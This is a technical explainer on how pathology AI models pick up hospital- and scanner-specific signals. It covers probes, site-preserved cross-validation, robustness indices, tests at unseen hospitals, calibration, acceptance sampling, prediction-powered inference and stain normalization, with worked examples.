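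No real hospital would reverse the link so neatly, so these figures describe a worst case. But a developer who collects slides from a referral centre and a screening programme could plausibly end up with the third training set, and a test set from the same two places would not reveal the problem.

### Train a classifier to name the hospital

The basic check requires only a record of where each slide came from. The developer runs the network on slides from several sites, saves the embeddings, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the site from them. All of a patient's slides must go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe may identify the site by recognizing the patient. Repeating the check within one type of cancer also helps, because a probe could otherwise identify a hospital by its speciality.

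Probes nearly always succeed at identifying the hospital. Kömen and colleagues applied them to lung cancer tiles from five TCGA sites, where guessing would be right 20% of the time, and accuracy was above 90% for most of the nine models. For the two Dutch hospitals, it was almost perfect. Colour normalization reduced accuracy, but for most models it stayed above 80% on the TCGA sites and above 97% on the Dutch hospitals.

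A probe can identify the hospital from a network's embeddings even if the network was never trained on pathology slides. Dehkharghanian and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the 24 largest contributors to TCGA. The probe was right 70% of the time using embeddings from a network trained on everyday photographs, and 86% of the time using embeddings from KimiaNet, which has the same design but was trained to classify cancers in TCGA. KimiaNet's embeddings also gave higher accuracy within each of the 30 cancer types, so the improvement can't come only from information about which cancers a hospital treats. Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet learned to use site signatures to classify cancers.

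A high probe score shows that information about the hospital is available to the diagnostic classifier, but not that the classifier uses it. For example, an embedding might consist of two numbers, one that rises with the amount of tumour and one that differs between hospitals. A probe would identify the hospital perfectly from the second number, even if the classifier gave weight only to the first.

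Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, used chest X-rays to demonstrate the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. Earlier researchers had found that a probe could predict patients' race from a disease detector's embeddings, and had inferred that the detector was likely to use race. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test and got AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for the three racial groups. They got 0.77 to 0.79 from a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 to 0.75 from an untrained network with random weights. They compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* likewise concludes that how strongly a model encodes a patient characteristic is a poor measure of how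 much the model uses it.

A low score is more informative, since a classifier can't use information that isn't there. But a failed linear probe rules out only linear use of the site, and a more complex diagnostic classifier might still detect it. Low scores are rare enough that this seldom matters. To find out whether a model uses the site, a developer has to change the link between site and diagnosis and see whether performance changes, as Kömen and colleagues did.

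### Keep each hospital on one side of the split

Howard and colleagues combined both kinds of test in a study of six cancer types in TCGA. First they trained a network to predict the site from the image. Its AUC for distinguishing each site from all the others, averaged over sites, ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. When they gave a similar network the patients' clinical characteristics instead of the images, its average AUC was only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the result.

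They also tried several ways to standardize colour. These made the site harder to predict, but the average AUC for predicting it stayed above 0.85 for every method and cancer type. Converting the images to greyscale had the largest effect. Colour correction does little to change texture, such as the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and texture differed between hospitals even more than colour did.

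Howard and colleagues compared the influence of stain and biology in a simulation with breast cancer slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They picked 23 of 69 patients as an arbitrary target group and trained a network to recognize them. Across runs, they varied how many of the 23 had tumours without estrogen receptors, a biological difference visible in the tissue. They also varied how many of the 23 slides received an artificial stain change, which raised hue, saturation and brightness by at most 5%.

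Without the stain change, the network recognized the target group more accurately as the group's biology became more distinct. This pattern disappeared as more slides received the stain change. When all 23 had it, the AUC was 1.00, and the most effective normalization lowered it only to 0.934. Howard and colleagues infer that networks identify hospitals so well mainly because of technical differences rather than differences between patients. The simulation is small and can't establish what happens in real hospitals, but it shows that a colour change of a few percent can outweigh a real difference in the tumour.

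The second part of the study tested whether site signatures inflate published accuracy. Developers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, three groups called folds, train on two and test on the third, and repeat until each fold has been the test set. Standard cross-validation ignores the site, so slides from one hospital appear in both the training and test folds, and a shortcut learned from the training slides also works on the test slides. Howard and colleagues' site-preserved cross-validation puts all the slides from a site in the same fold.

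Assigning whole hospitals at random could leave one fold with nearly all the patients who have a rare mutation. Howard and colleagues therefore let software choose the assignment that minimizes

Error = Σ_f Σ_c ( Σ_s m(s,c) · n(s,f) − (1/k) · Σ_s n(s,f) )²

Here m(s,c) is 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 otherwise, n(s,f) is the number of patients at site s in category f, such as "mutation present", and k is the number of folds. Each site must belong to exactly one fold. If 90 patients have the mutation and there are three folds, the target is 30 per fold. For 32 of the 58 features in the study, the software balanced the folds as well as standard cross-validation did. Seven features had serious imbalances, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

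Howard and colleagues then trained models to predict all 58 features using both standard and site-preserved cross-validation. AUC was 0.069 lower on average with site-preserved cross-validation, and individual results ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. With standard cross-validation, 56 of the features appeared predictable. For 20 of those, AUC was no longer significantly better than chance when the hospitals were kept apart.

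The losses varied with how directly the feature affects the tissue's appearance. HER2 status in breast cancer and tumour grade in head and neck cancer showed no loss, and estrogen receptor status lost little. Performance in predicting RHOA mutations in head and neck cancer fell from 0.733 to 0.470. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients, it fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to chance. The University of Chicago was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Models trained with standard cross-validation were significantly more likely to misclassify its European patients as African, apparently because the models used the hospital as evidence of ancestry.

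A fall in AUC under this rule doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. Part of the fall may come from the ordinary difficulty of an unfamiliar stain, and some of the mutations were so rare that chance could explain a large change. The rule can also hide a real association that exists at only one hospital. But a developer who plans to sell a model to new hospitals needs an estimate that includes all these losses, and site-preserved cross-validation provides one without new data. It also seems to identify predictions that will stay accurate at new hospitals. Predictions of microsatellite instability and BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer lost little accuracy under the rule, and earlier studies, including one by the same group, had already confirmed on outside data that models can predict both.

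Many developers still don't follow the rule. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) traced TCGA barcodes through the training and test data of models that combine slides with text. Between 92.3% and 100% of the test cases also appeared in the training data, and the overlap in hospitals was almost complete. Scores on those benchmarks therefore can't show whether a model has learned to recognize disease or has memorized hospitals or even individual patients.

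### What the nearest neighbours have in common

Site-preserved cross-validation tests a finished diagnostic model. So many of these models are now built on the same few foundation models that researchers also want to compare the embeddings before building classifiers on them. Probes are of limited use for this because nearly all of them score close to 100%. It is more useful to measure whether the disease or the hospital has more influence on which images get similar embeddings.

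de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile's embedding. They divided the number that shared the tile's cancer type by the number that shared its hospital. Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

They also examined mistakes made by a classifier that assigns each tile the most common cancer type among its neighbours, and looked up which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. The analysis used two cancers and five hospitals, so if the hospital made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the tile's own hospital. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

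This work grew into PathoROB, a public benchmark published in June 2026 by a team from the Berlin machine learning institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics and other partners. It covers 20 foundation models and about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centers, in 28 biological classes such as tumour types and kinds of normal tissue. Probes identified a tile's medical center with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one failure, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

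PathoROB's robustness index improves on the earlier ratio by leaving out neighbours that say nothing about the contest between disease and hospital. A neighbour that shares both the tile's class and its hospital could be close for either reason, and one that shares neither is close for some other reason. This leaves two types:

- SO neighbours have the same class but come from another hospital.
- OS neighbours have another class but come from the same hospital.

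The index counts both types among the k nearest neighbours of every tile, ignoring tiles from the same slide, and then pools the counts:

Robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

It is 1 if only disease matters, 0 if only the hospital does, and 0.5 if the two types are equally common. The invented example below uses four tiles and k = 5.

| Tile | Same class, same hospital | Same class, other hospital (SO) | Other class, same hospital (OS) | Both different |
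|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The index is 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.44, so the hospital has slightly more influence than the disease. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 models in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. BIFOLD reports that the best results came from larger models trained on more varied data and from models trained on images together with text.

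### Tiles that the index leaves out

Tile 3 in the example has no effect on the index, because all five of its neighbours share both its class and its hospital. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports that most tiles in Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, are like this. Camelyon contains 20,400 tumour and normal tiles from two hospitals, and between 10% and 46% of them count towards the index, depending on the model.

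The cause is the choice of k. PathoROB's procedure finds the k at which each model's neighbours best predict the class, then uses the median of these values for all models. The best predictors are tiles of the same class from the same hospital, which make up about 90% of the selected neighbours on Camelyon, so the chosen k is small. It is 11, but the first informative neighbour is typically around the 149th. The tiles that count also differ between models, so two models' scores are based on different sets of images. The problem is much smaller on the other two datasets that Grisi and colleagues tested, where 67% to 100% of tiles count on one and 99% to 100% on the other.

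Their alternative gives every tile its own score. It searches outwards from the tile until it has found the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and compares the average distances:

Margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

The margin lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that tile 3 shows tumour, and that its average distance is 0.30 to the nearest tumour tiles from the other hospital and 0.20 to the nearest normal tiles from its own hospital. Its margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.30) = −0.2. The negative value means that the hospital matters more than the tumour for this tile, which the index ignored.

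The table shows results on Camelyon for six of the 20 models that Grisi and colleagues tested. The second column gives the accuracy of a probe that predicts the hospital from the nearest neighbours.

| Model | Hospital identified | Robustness index | Tiles counted in index | Median margin | Tiles with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
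| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.662 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.108 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12.1% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

Every model has some tiles for which the hospital matters at least as much as the disease. CONCH has nearly twice as many as Virchow2, although the two models have the same median margin. In the worst tenth of tiles, the average margin was negative for all 20 models on all three datasets, including the oesophageal dataset, where every model's median was positive. If those tiles come disproportionately from one hospital or one rare type of tumour, a good average will hide a serious weakness, though Grisi and colleagues haven't yet shown that the margin can be used to find such a group.

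The new measure ranks models on Camelyon in nearly the same order as the robustness index, with a correlation of 0.95. The accuracy of the nearest-neighbour probe predicts the order almost as well, with a correlation of −0.94, so a team that only wants to choose between foundation models can learn most of what it needs from that simple check. The absolute value of the index on Camelyon calls for more caution, because the fewest tiles count there. Developers also use the index to score models they have fine-tuned for robustness, as in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports its largest gains on Camelyon.

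All these measures require naming the suspected cause in advance, and a center label covers several causes. A model may also have been trained on the test images. Midnight-12k, trained only on TCGA, came first by a wide margin on PathoROB's TCGA tiles but seventh on Camelyon. Prior exposure is probably only part of the reason, because Phikon was also trained only on TCGA and did poorly on both datasets.

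### Is it harmful to encode the hospital?

The hospital dominates Hibou-L's embeddings for 99.3% of tiles, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier built on those embeddings separates tumour from normal tissue with 97% accuracy. It succeeds because a tumour tile's closest neighbours are other tumour tiles from the same hospital. If the training set lacks those tiles, the next closest are normal tiles from that hospital, and the classifier calls the tumour normal. The harm from a strong site signature therefore depends on the training set.

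Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on all 20 models' embeddings while raising Cramér's V from 0 to 1, and tested them on balanced data. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on hospitals absent from training, because other differences also affect performance there. For Aubreville's mitosis detectors, described earlier, there was almost no relation between how recognizable a scanner was and how much performance fell. The findings are compatible because Aubreville changed the scanner without linking it to the label, so the scanner offered no shortcut for predicting the label.

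Carretero and colleagues found the same danger in classifiers that score whole slides. They tested six foundation models on four tasks, each with slides from two centers, and accuracy generally fell as V rose. The size of the drop depended on the task, the foundation model and the method of combining tiles. CONCH and KEEP, both trained on images and text, still distinguished two types of breast cancer well when V was high, while most other combinations became substantially less accurate.

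An embedding can arguably contain information about the hospital, provided the developer balances the training data. Foundation models learn by capturing differences between images, including real differences between hospitals. Kömen and colleagues found that newer models such as UNI and Virchow encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones but lost somewhat less accuracy when the training data were moderately unbalanced.

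de Jong and colleagues disagree. They expect the parts of an embedding that represent the hospital to overlap with those that represent disease, partly because hospitals treat different patients, so a later correction is unlikely to remove one without damaging the other. They also found that the tiles a nearest-neighbour classifier got wrong because of the hospital were more often wrong under logistic regression, which is free to ignore irrelevant parts of the embedding. This is suggestive, although some tiles may simply be hard for any classifier.

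Balancing the data has practical limits too. A developer can't balance for a scanner that nobody recorded, and a rare cancer may come from only one hospital. Balancing also doesn't help image search, in which a pathologist submits a slide and the software retrieves the most similar cases. Search has no trained classifier that could learn to ignore the hospital, and Dehkharghanian and colleagues found that site signatures interfere with its results. Strongly encoding the hospital is therefore a defect in any search tool, whereas the risk for a diagnostic classifier depends mainly on how diagnoses are distributed across hospitals in its training data. Anyone validating a classifier should ask to see a table of that distribution.

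## Test on hospitals the model has never seen

Balanced training data make a model less likely to learn a shortcut, but they can't show how well it will do at a new hospital. Site-preserved cross-validation estimates this by moving hospitals in and out of the training data. A stricter test keeps data from some hospitals out of the developer's decisions until the model is finished. CAMELYON17-WILDS follows this design, and its results depend heavily on the details of the test.

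### Keep separate hospitals for choosing and for testing

After training, a developer has to choose between versions of the model, which may differ in network design, training time or threshold. If the developer picks the version that scores best at one hospital, that score will be too high, because the version may suit that hospital's slides by luck. CAMELYON17-WILDS therefore reserves its fourth hospital for choosing the version and its fifth for the final test.

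*Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) describes a different split of the same data, with three hospitals for development and two for evaluation only. This gives results from two new hospitals instead of one, but the developer must choose between model versions using only the three development hospitals, which turns out to be risky. With five hospitals, it's hard both to choose a version well and to test it on a varied set of new hospitals.

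The score at familiar hospitals is the baseline for measuring any loss, so it also needs care. In CAMELYON17-WILDS, it comes from other tiles of the training slides. Koyun (2026) split the tiles at random in *PRISM*, a benchmark of foundation models, because tumour is spread unevenly among the slides. Splitting by slide would have made the share of tumour tiles range from 0.1% to 83% across the parts of the data. Koyun treats the results at familiar hospitals as an upper bound. A drop from such a baseline combines the effects of a new hospital and new patients. A developer with enough slides can separate the two by also testing on new patients from the training hospitals.

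The size of the performance drop in CAMELYON17-WILDS is not typical of new hospitals in general, because Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift substantially reduced performance. They left out several realistic shifts that did not. The test is too easy in one respect, because it leaves out differences in labelling. All five hospitals' slides belong to one Dutch collection with a single definition of tumour.

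### Train the network more than once

A random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training tiles, so a different seed produces a slightly different network. The difference usually matters little at hospitals in the training data. But when Koh and colleagues trained a standard network ten times, changing only the seed, its accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

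With that much variation, comparing single runs is nearly worthless. The difference between two runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 9 points (6.4 × √2), so a new training method could appear to gain 9 points without being any better. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of the mean to about 2 points (6.4 / √10). Reporting only the best run is worse than reporting a random one, because the best of ten runs will on average be about 10 points above the mean if the results follow a normal distribution.

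*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) reports the same instability in AUC. A small network trained from scratch on three of the hospitals reached about 0.998 on familiar hospitals but averaged 0.754 on a new one, with a standard deviation of 0.059 over five seeds. The researchers chose when to stop training by accuracy at the familiar hospitals, which could hardly improve further.

Judging a training method takes several runs, but a hospital installs one trained network, and the average of ten runs doesn't show whether that network is one of the good ones. A validation report should therefore give both the spread of results across random seeds and the results for the exact version for sale. The network should be tested again after any retraining, even on the same data.

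### Many models fit the training data equally well

The seed is only one source of variation. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of models on several datasets and compared their accuracy on familiar and new data. For most shifts, the two were closely related. With satellite images, for example, accuracy on familiar images explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on new ones, after both scales were transformed, so a developer could choose the model that scored best on familiar images.

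That strategy fails in CAMELYON17-WILDS. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained large after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, so random seeds alone don't explain it. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not make accuracy at the familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy at the new one. Heavily varying the training images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

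The usual explanation is underspecification, which means that the training data fit many models that behave differently elsewhere. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network can use two features of a tile: how irregular its nuclei are (A) and how blue it is (B). Tumours are often packed with nuclei, so at the training hospitals both features equal +1 in tumour tiles and −1 in normal ones. The network calculates

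score = w · A + (1 − w) · B

and calls a tile tumour if the score is positive. Any w from 0 to 1 classifies every training tile correctly.

A new hospital leaves its slides in hematoxylin for longer, which adds 3 to B in every tile. A normal tile then scores −w + 2(1 − w), or 2 − 3w. If w is 0.8, the score is −0.4 and the network still classifies the tile correctly. If w is 0.5, the score is +0.5 and the network classifies every normal tile as tumour. On a test set that is half tumour, the first network is 100% accurate and the second 50%. Nothing in the training data favours one over the other, so the random seed may determine which one training produces. This failure can occur even if every training hospital supplies the same proportion of tumours, so the balance table recommended earlier would not reveal it.

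In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) define the degree of underspecification as the share of possible models of a given design that do well on both the training and the familiar validation data but disagree on new data. Counting all such models is impossible, so they train several at once and penalize any two for responding to the same changes in the image. If the models all remain accurate on familiar data, the data did not determine which features to use. Teney and colleagues conclude that a developer can't tell from accuracy on familiar data which model will work elsewhere without adding an assumption or further evidence.

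The fourth hospital in CAMELYON17-WILDS provides such evidence, but only about the differences it contains. In the example, both networks would score perfectly on a hospital whose slides were slightly bluer, with 0.5 added to B. Several hospitals that differ in stain and scanner are therefore better for choosing between networks than one large hospital. The simulated stains described earlier can add extremes that none of these hospitals has.

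### Report each hospital, and calibration beside accuracy

Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, on CAMELYON17-WILDS. Its accuracy was 96.6% at the hospitals in its training data, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new ones. The average for the new hospitals, 73%, is almost six points away from either result, and a pooled figure would depend mostly on which hospital supplied more tiles. A table with one row per hospital avoids both problems. The lowest accuracy deserves particular attention because the model could easily do as badly at the next hospital.

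The network's predictions were also too low, averaging 0.339 across the two new hospitals although half the tiles contained tumour. Accuracy alone would not show whether the errors were mainly missed tumours or false alarms, which have very different consequences for patients.

A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into M bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency of tumour:

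ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · | observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m |

Here n_m is the number of tiles in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 tiles a probability of 0.1 and 40 tiles a probability of 0.8. If 18 of the 60 and 32 of the 40 contain tumour, the observed frequencies are 0.3 and 0.8, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The ECE doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low, so a report should also include the values for each bin.

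Koyun measured AUC and expected calibration error (ECE) for all 20 ways of training on one of the five hospitals and testing on another. Averaged over eight foundation models, AUC varied little with the training or test hospital. Calibration varied more, mainly with the test hospital. The standard deviation of the average ECE was 0.043 across test hospitals and 0.020 across training hospitals. Good calibration at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will be well calibrated at another.

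A developer can try to improve calibration with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to move all the probabilities towards or away from 0.5. Koyun chose this number using labelled tiles from the training hospital and applied it at the new one. The scaling usually helped, but it made the expected calibration error worse in 16% of cases, and a hospital would need its own labelled slides to know whether this had happened there.

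### Foundation models narrow the gap

Most of these results come from networks trained from scratch on tiles from three hospitals. Classifiers built on foundation models do much better. In Koyun's tests, which did not use the official split, each classifier was trained on 14,000 tiles from a single hospital. Average AUC at other hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general model of photographs and text, to 0.996 for Virchow2, compared with 0.754 for the small network trained from scratch.

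In *THUNDER*, Marza, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) come closest to a comparison on the official split. They tested 23 models on 16 datasets, including CAMELYON17-WILDS. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's embeddings and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on tumour and normal tiles.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 98.9% |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.7% |
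| Midnight | 98.3% |
| CONCH | 97.2% |
| Virchow2 | 90.1% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 83.8% |

Marza and colleagues intended to follow the official splits where they existed. But they list only 302,436 images for this dataset, which is the size of the training set alone, so the test tiles may not have come from the fifth hospital.

Virchow2's position is surprising because it had the best AUC in Koyun's tests. The loss apparently arose in the linear classifier trained on the full data rather than in the model's embeddings. When Marza and colleagues gave a simpler classifier just two labelled tiles of each class, balanced accuracy rose to 95.4%. As with scanner changes, a high AUC can't replace testing the finished classifier at its own threshold.

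Foundation models also make it harder to know which hospitals a model has never seen. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) evaluates classifiers on the official split using embeddings from Phikon, but states that the results are not a standard WILDS leaderboard entry because Phikon was trained on outside data. Many other foundation models were trained on private collections, so outsiders can't check whether the test hospital's slides were among them. A hospital considering a model can avoid this uncertainty by testing it on slides made after the developer finished training.

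### Accept a model at one new hospital

A hospital rarely has the staff to label thousands of slides before it installs a model, so it has to decide whether to use the model from a small sample. The sample should be a random selection of the patients whose cases the model will handle, spread over several weeks to include day-to-day variation in staining. The hospital runs the model with its final threshold, and pathologists diagnose the cases without seeing the model's answers.

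If the model is right in a proportion p of n independent cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 180 correct answers out of 200, the measured accuracy is 0.9 and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.09 / 200) = 0.042. The true accuracy is plausibly between about 86% and 94%. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

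The hospital should set its minimum accuracy before it sees the results. If it requires the lower end of the interval to be at least 85%, the model must get 179 of the 200 cases right. This protects patients, because a model whose true accuracy is 85% would pass only about 4% of the time. But a model whose true accuracy is 90% would still fail about 35% of the time, so failing doesn't prove that a model is bad. A hospital that wants to avoid rejecting good models needs a larger sample or a lower minimum.

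The formula assumes independent cases, but tiles from one slide are not independent. If a slide's stain causes the model to misclassify one tile, it will probably misclassify many others on that slide. For equal-sized groups of m tiles whose errors have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1) · r). The ten slides in the final test of CAMELYON17-WILDS have about 8,500 tiles each. If r were 0.1, all 85,054 tiles would provide as much information as 100 independent ones. Marza and colleagues give Virchow2 a 95% interval of 89.9% to 90.3%. An interval that narrow is possible only if tiles are treated as independent, and it provides little information about how the model would do on new patients.

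Overall accuracy can also hide a failure to find rare cancers. If 5% of patients have cancer, a model that labels every slide benign is 95% accurate. The important figure is sensitivity, the proportion of cancers that the model finds, which can be measured only on patients who have cancer. The table shows how little evidence about sensitivity 200 random cases provide. Its intervals use an exact method because the formula above is unreliable for small numbers.

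| Share of patients with cancer | Expected cancers in 200 cases | Cancers found, in this example | 95% interval for sensitivity | Random cases needed to measure 90% sensitivity to within 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 90 | 82% to 95% | about 430 |
| 5% | 10 | 9 | 55% to 99.7% | about 4,300 |
| 1% | 2 | 2 | 16% to 100% | about 21,600 |

When only 1% of cases are cancer, a sample may contain so few cancers that a model can find them all and still miss most of those in the clinic. The practical solution is to estimate sensitivity from about 200 confirmed cancers in the archive and the false alarm rate from a separate sample of benign cases. The share of cancers in this collection is artificial, so the hospital has to calculate overall accuracy and the proportion of alarms that are correct from those two rates and its own frequency of disease. The collection should also include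 the subtle and early cancers that the hospital sees in practice, since a set of obvious ones would exaggerate sensitivity.

The random sample still allows a rough check of calibration. If the scores on 200 cases add up to 20 but only 10 patients have cancer, the model predicted twice as many cancers as there were. If the model were well calibrated, the number of cancers would vary around 20 with a standard deviation of at most 4.2, so a gap of 10 is unlikely to be due to chance.

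### Combine a few labels with many predictions

A hospital with 200 labelled cases may have thousands of unlabelled ones, and the model can score them all at almost no cost. Prediction-powered inference uses these scores to make an estimate more precise, while the labelled cases correct the model's errors. Vadlamani and colleagues give the estimator for an average as

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(X̃_j) + (1/n) · Σ ( Y_i − f(X_i) )

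Y is the true value and f is the prediction of it. The first term is the average prediction for the N unlabelled cases, and the second is the average amount by which predictions for the n labelled cases fall short of the true values.

Suppose the probability that the model assigns to its own diagnosis averages 0.95 over 5,000 unlabelled cases and 0.94 over 200 labelled ones. The model gets 180 of the labelled cases right, an accuracy of 0.90, so it is overconfident by 4 points. Subtracting this from the unlabelled average gives an estimated accuracy of 0.95 − 0.04 = 0.91.

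The gain in precision depends on how well f predicts Y. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f) / N + Var(Y − f) / n

compared with Var(Y) / n for the labels alone. Imagine a model that is 98% sure of four fifths of its diagnoses and 58% sure of the rest, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 90%, so Var(Y) is 0.09, while Var(Y − f) is 0.064. With 200 labels and 5,000 unlabelled cases, the margin shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.5, about what 275 labels would have given. That is a useful saving of pathologists' time, but a modest one, even though this model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

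The method doesn't require an accurate or well-calibrated model, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must be independent draws from the same population. If pathologists label mostly difficult cases, or if the labelled slides predate a change of scanner, the correction will be wrong for the unlabelled slides, and the narrower interval will give false confidence. For the same reason, labels from one hospital can't correct predictions at another. The labels must also be correct, and the model must not have been trained on them.

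A shift can cancel the benefit even when these conditions hold. Vadlamani and colleagues used their DenseNet's predictions to estimate the proportion of tumour tiles at the two new hospitals, not the model's accuracy. At several sample sizes, prediction-powered inference had a larger error than using the labels alone. A rough calculation shows why. For yes-or-no predictions, Var(Y − f) is the error rate minus the square of the average bias. With an error rate of 30% and predictions 0.16 too low on average, this variance is about 0.27. When half the tiles contain tumour, Var(Y) is only 0.25, so the predictions add more noise than they remove.

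A refinement called PPI++ limits this risk by using the labelled data to set the weight given to the predictions, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (used fully). With 100 labels, PPI++ intervals were 12.5% narrower than those from the labels alone. Vadlamani and colleagues also used the labels to adapt the predictions to the new hospitals, correcting each case with a version fitted without it. This made the intervals about 22% narrower. In their experiments on this dataset and one of satellite images, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 99% of the time. They sampled individual tiles, so a clinic that samples patients can't assume the same gains.

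Unlabelled cases help least with rare cancers. If the 200 labelled cases include no missed cancer, the correction doesn't account for such errors, however many slides the model scores. A hospital can label more of the cases that are likely to be cancer if it records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. It still needs to label some cases that the model classifies as benign with high confidence, because the missed cancers are among them.

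## Normalize the colours before the model sees them

When a model does badly at a new hospital, one remedy is stain normalization, which makes that hospital's images look more like the training images by matching their colours to a reference before the model processes them. It requires no diagnoses from the new hospital. In *Benchmarking Pathology Feature Extractors for Whole Slide Image Classification*, Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2023) say it has been a standard step for more than two decades. They also argue that developers can now skip it, which other researchers dispute.

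### From colour to amount of dye

A pixel's red, green and blue values record how much light passes through the tissue, and they aren't proportional to the amount of dye. Each layer of dye absorbs the same fraction of the light that reaches it. If one layer lets through half the green light, two layers let through a quarter and three an eighth. The Beer-Lambert law turns this into a quantity that does rise in proportion to the dye, called optical density (OD):

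OD = −ln(I / I₀)

I is the pixel's value in one colour channel, and I₀ is the value for clear glass, typically 255. For a pixel with red 200, green 120 and blue 180, the densities are

- red: −ln(200 / 255) = 0.24
- green: −ln(120 / 255) = 0.75
- blue: −ln(180 / 255) = 0.35

The dyes absorb green light most strongly, so the pixel looks pinkish purple. Doubling the dye would double all three densities, but the pixel values would fall to 157, 56 and 127, each by a different factor. Some programs use base-10 logarithms, which divides every density by 2.3 and makes no other difference.

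The densities of two dyes in the same spot add up:

OD = h · s_H + e · s_E

Here s_H and s_E are the densities that one unit of hematoxylin and one unit of eosin produce in the three channels, and h and e are the amounts of each. If s_H is (0.6, 0.7, 0.5) and s_E is (0.1, 0.9, 0.33), the pixel above contains 0.3 units of hematoxylin and 0.6 of eosin. Their densities in the red channel, for example, add up to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24.

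Once software has calculated the two amounts, it can change them separately. If the reference slides contain twice as much hematoxylin, it raises h to 0.6, leaves e unchanged and converts the densities back into a colour. The pixel becomes (168, 98, 155), which is darker and slightly bluer. Finding s_H and s_E is difficult for a slide whose dyes nobody has measured.

### Four ways to change the colours

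Reinhard's method avoids the problem by ignoring the dyes. As Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemaNorm*, it matches the mean and standard deviation of each channel in LAB, a colour system that separates lightness from two scales of hue. For each channel,

new value = (old value − source mean) · (reference SD / source SD) + reference mean

If lightness has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10 in the source image, and 60 and 15 in the reference, a pixel with a lightness of 80 changes to (80 − 70) × 15/10 + 60 = 75. The means depend on the tissue as well as the stain, so an image of pale fat will come out too dark if the reference is full of nuclei.

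Macenko's method estimates the colours of the two dyes from the image itself:

1. Convert every pixel to optical density and discard the nearly clear ones.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the direction in which the densities vary most and then the direction, at right angles to it, that explains most of the rest. With only two dyes, nearly all the pixels should lie close to the plane through these directions.
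3. Measure each pixel's angle within the plane. Pixels with almost pure hematoxylin are at one end of the range and those with almost pure eosin at the other. The method takes angles close to the two ends, such as the 1st and 99th percentiles, as the colours of the dyes, so a few odd pixels have little effect.
4. Calculate the amount of each dye in every pixel, as in the example above.
5. Scale the amounts so that a high percentile matches the reference, and rebuild the image using the reference's dye colours.

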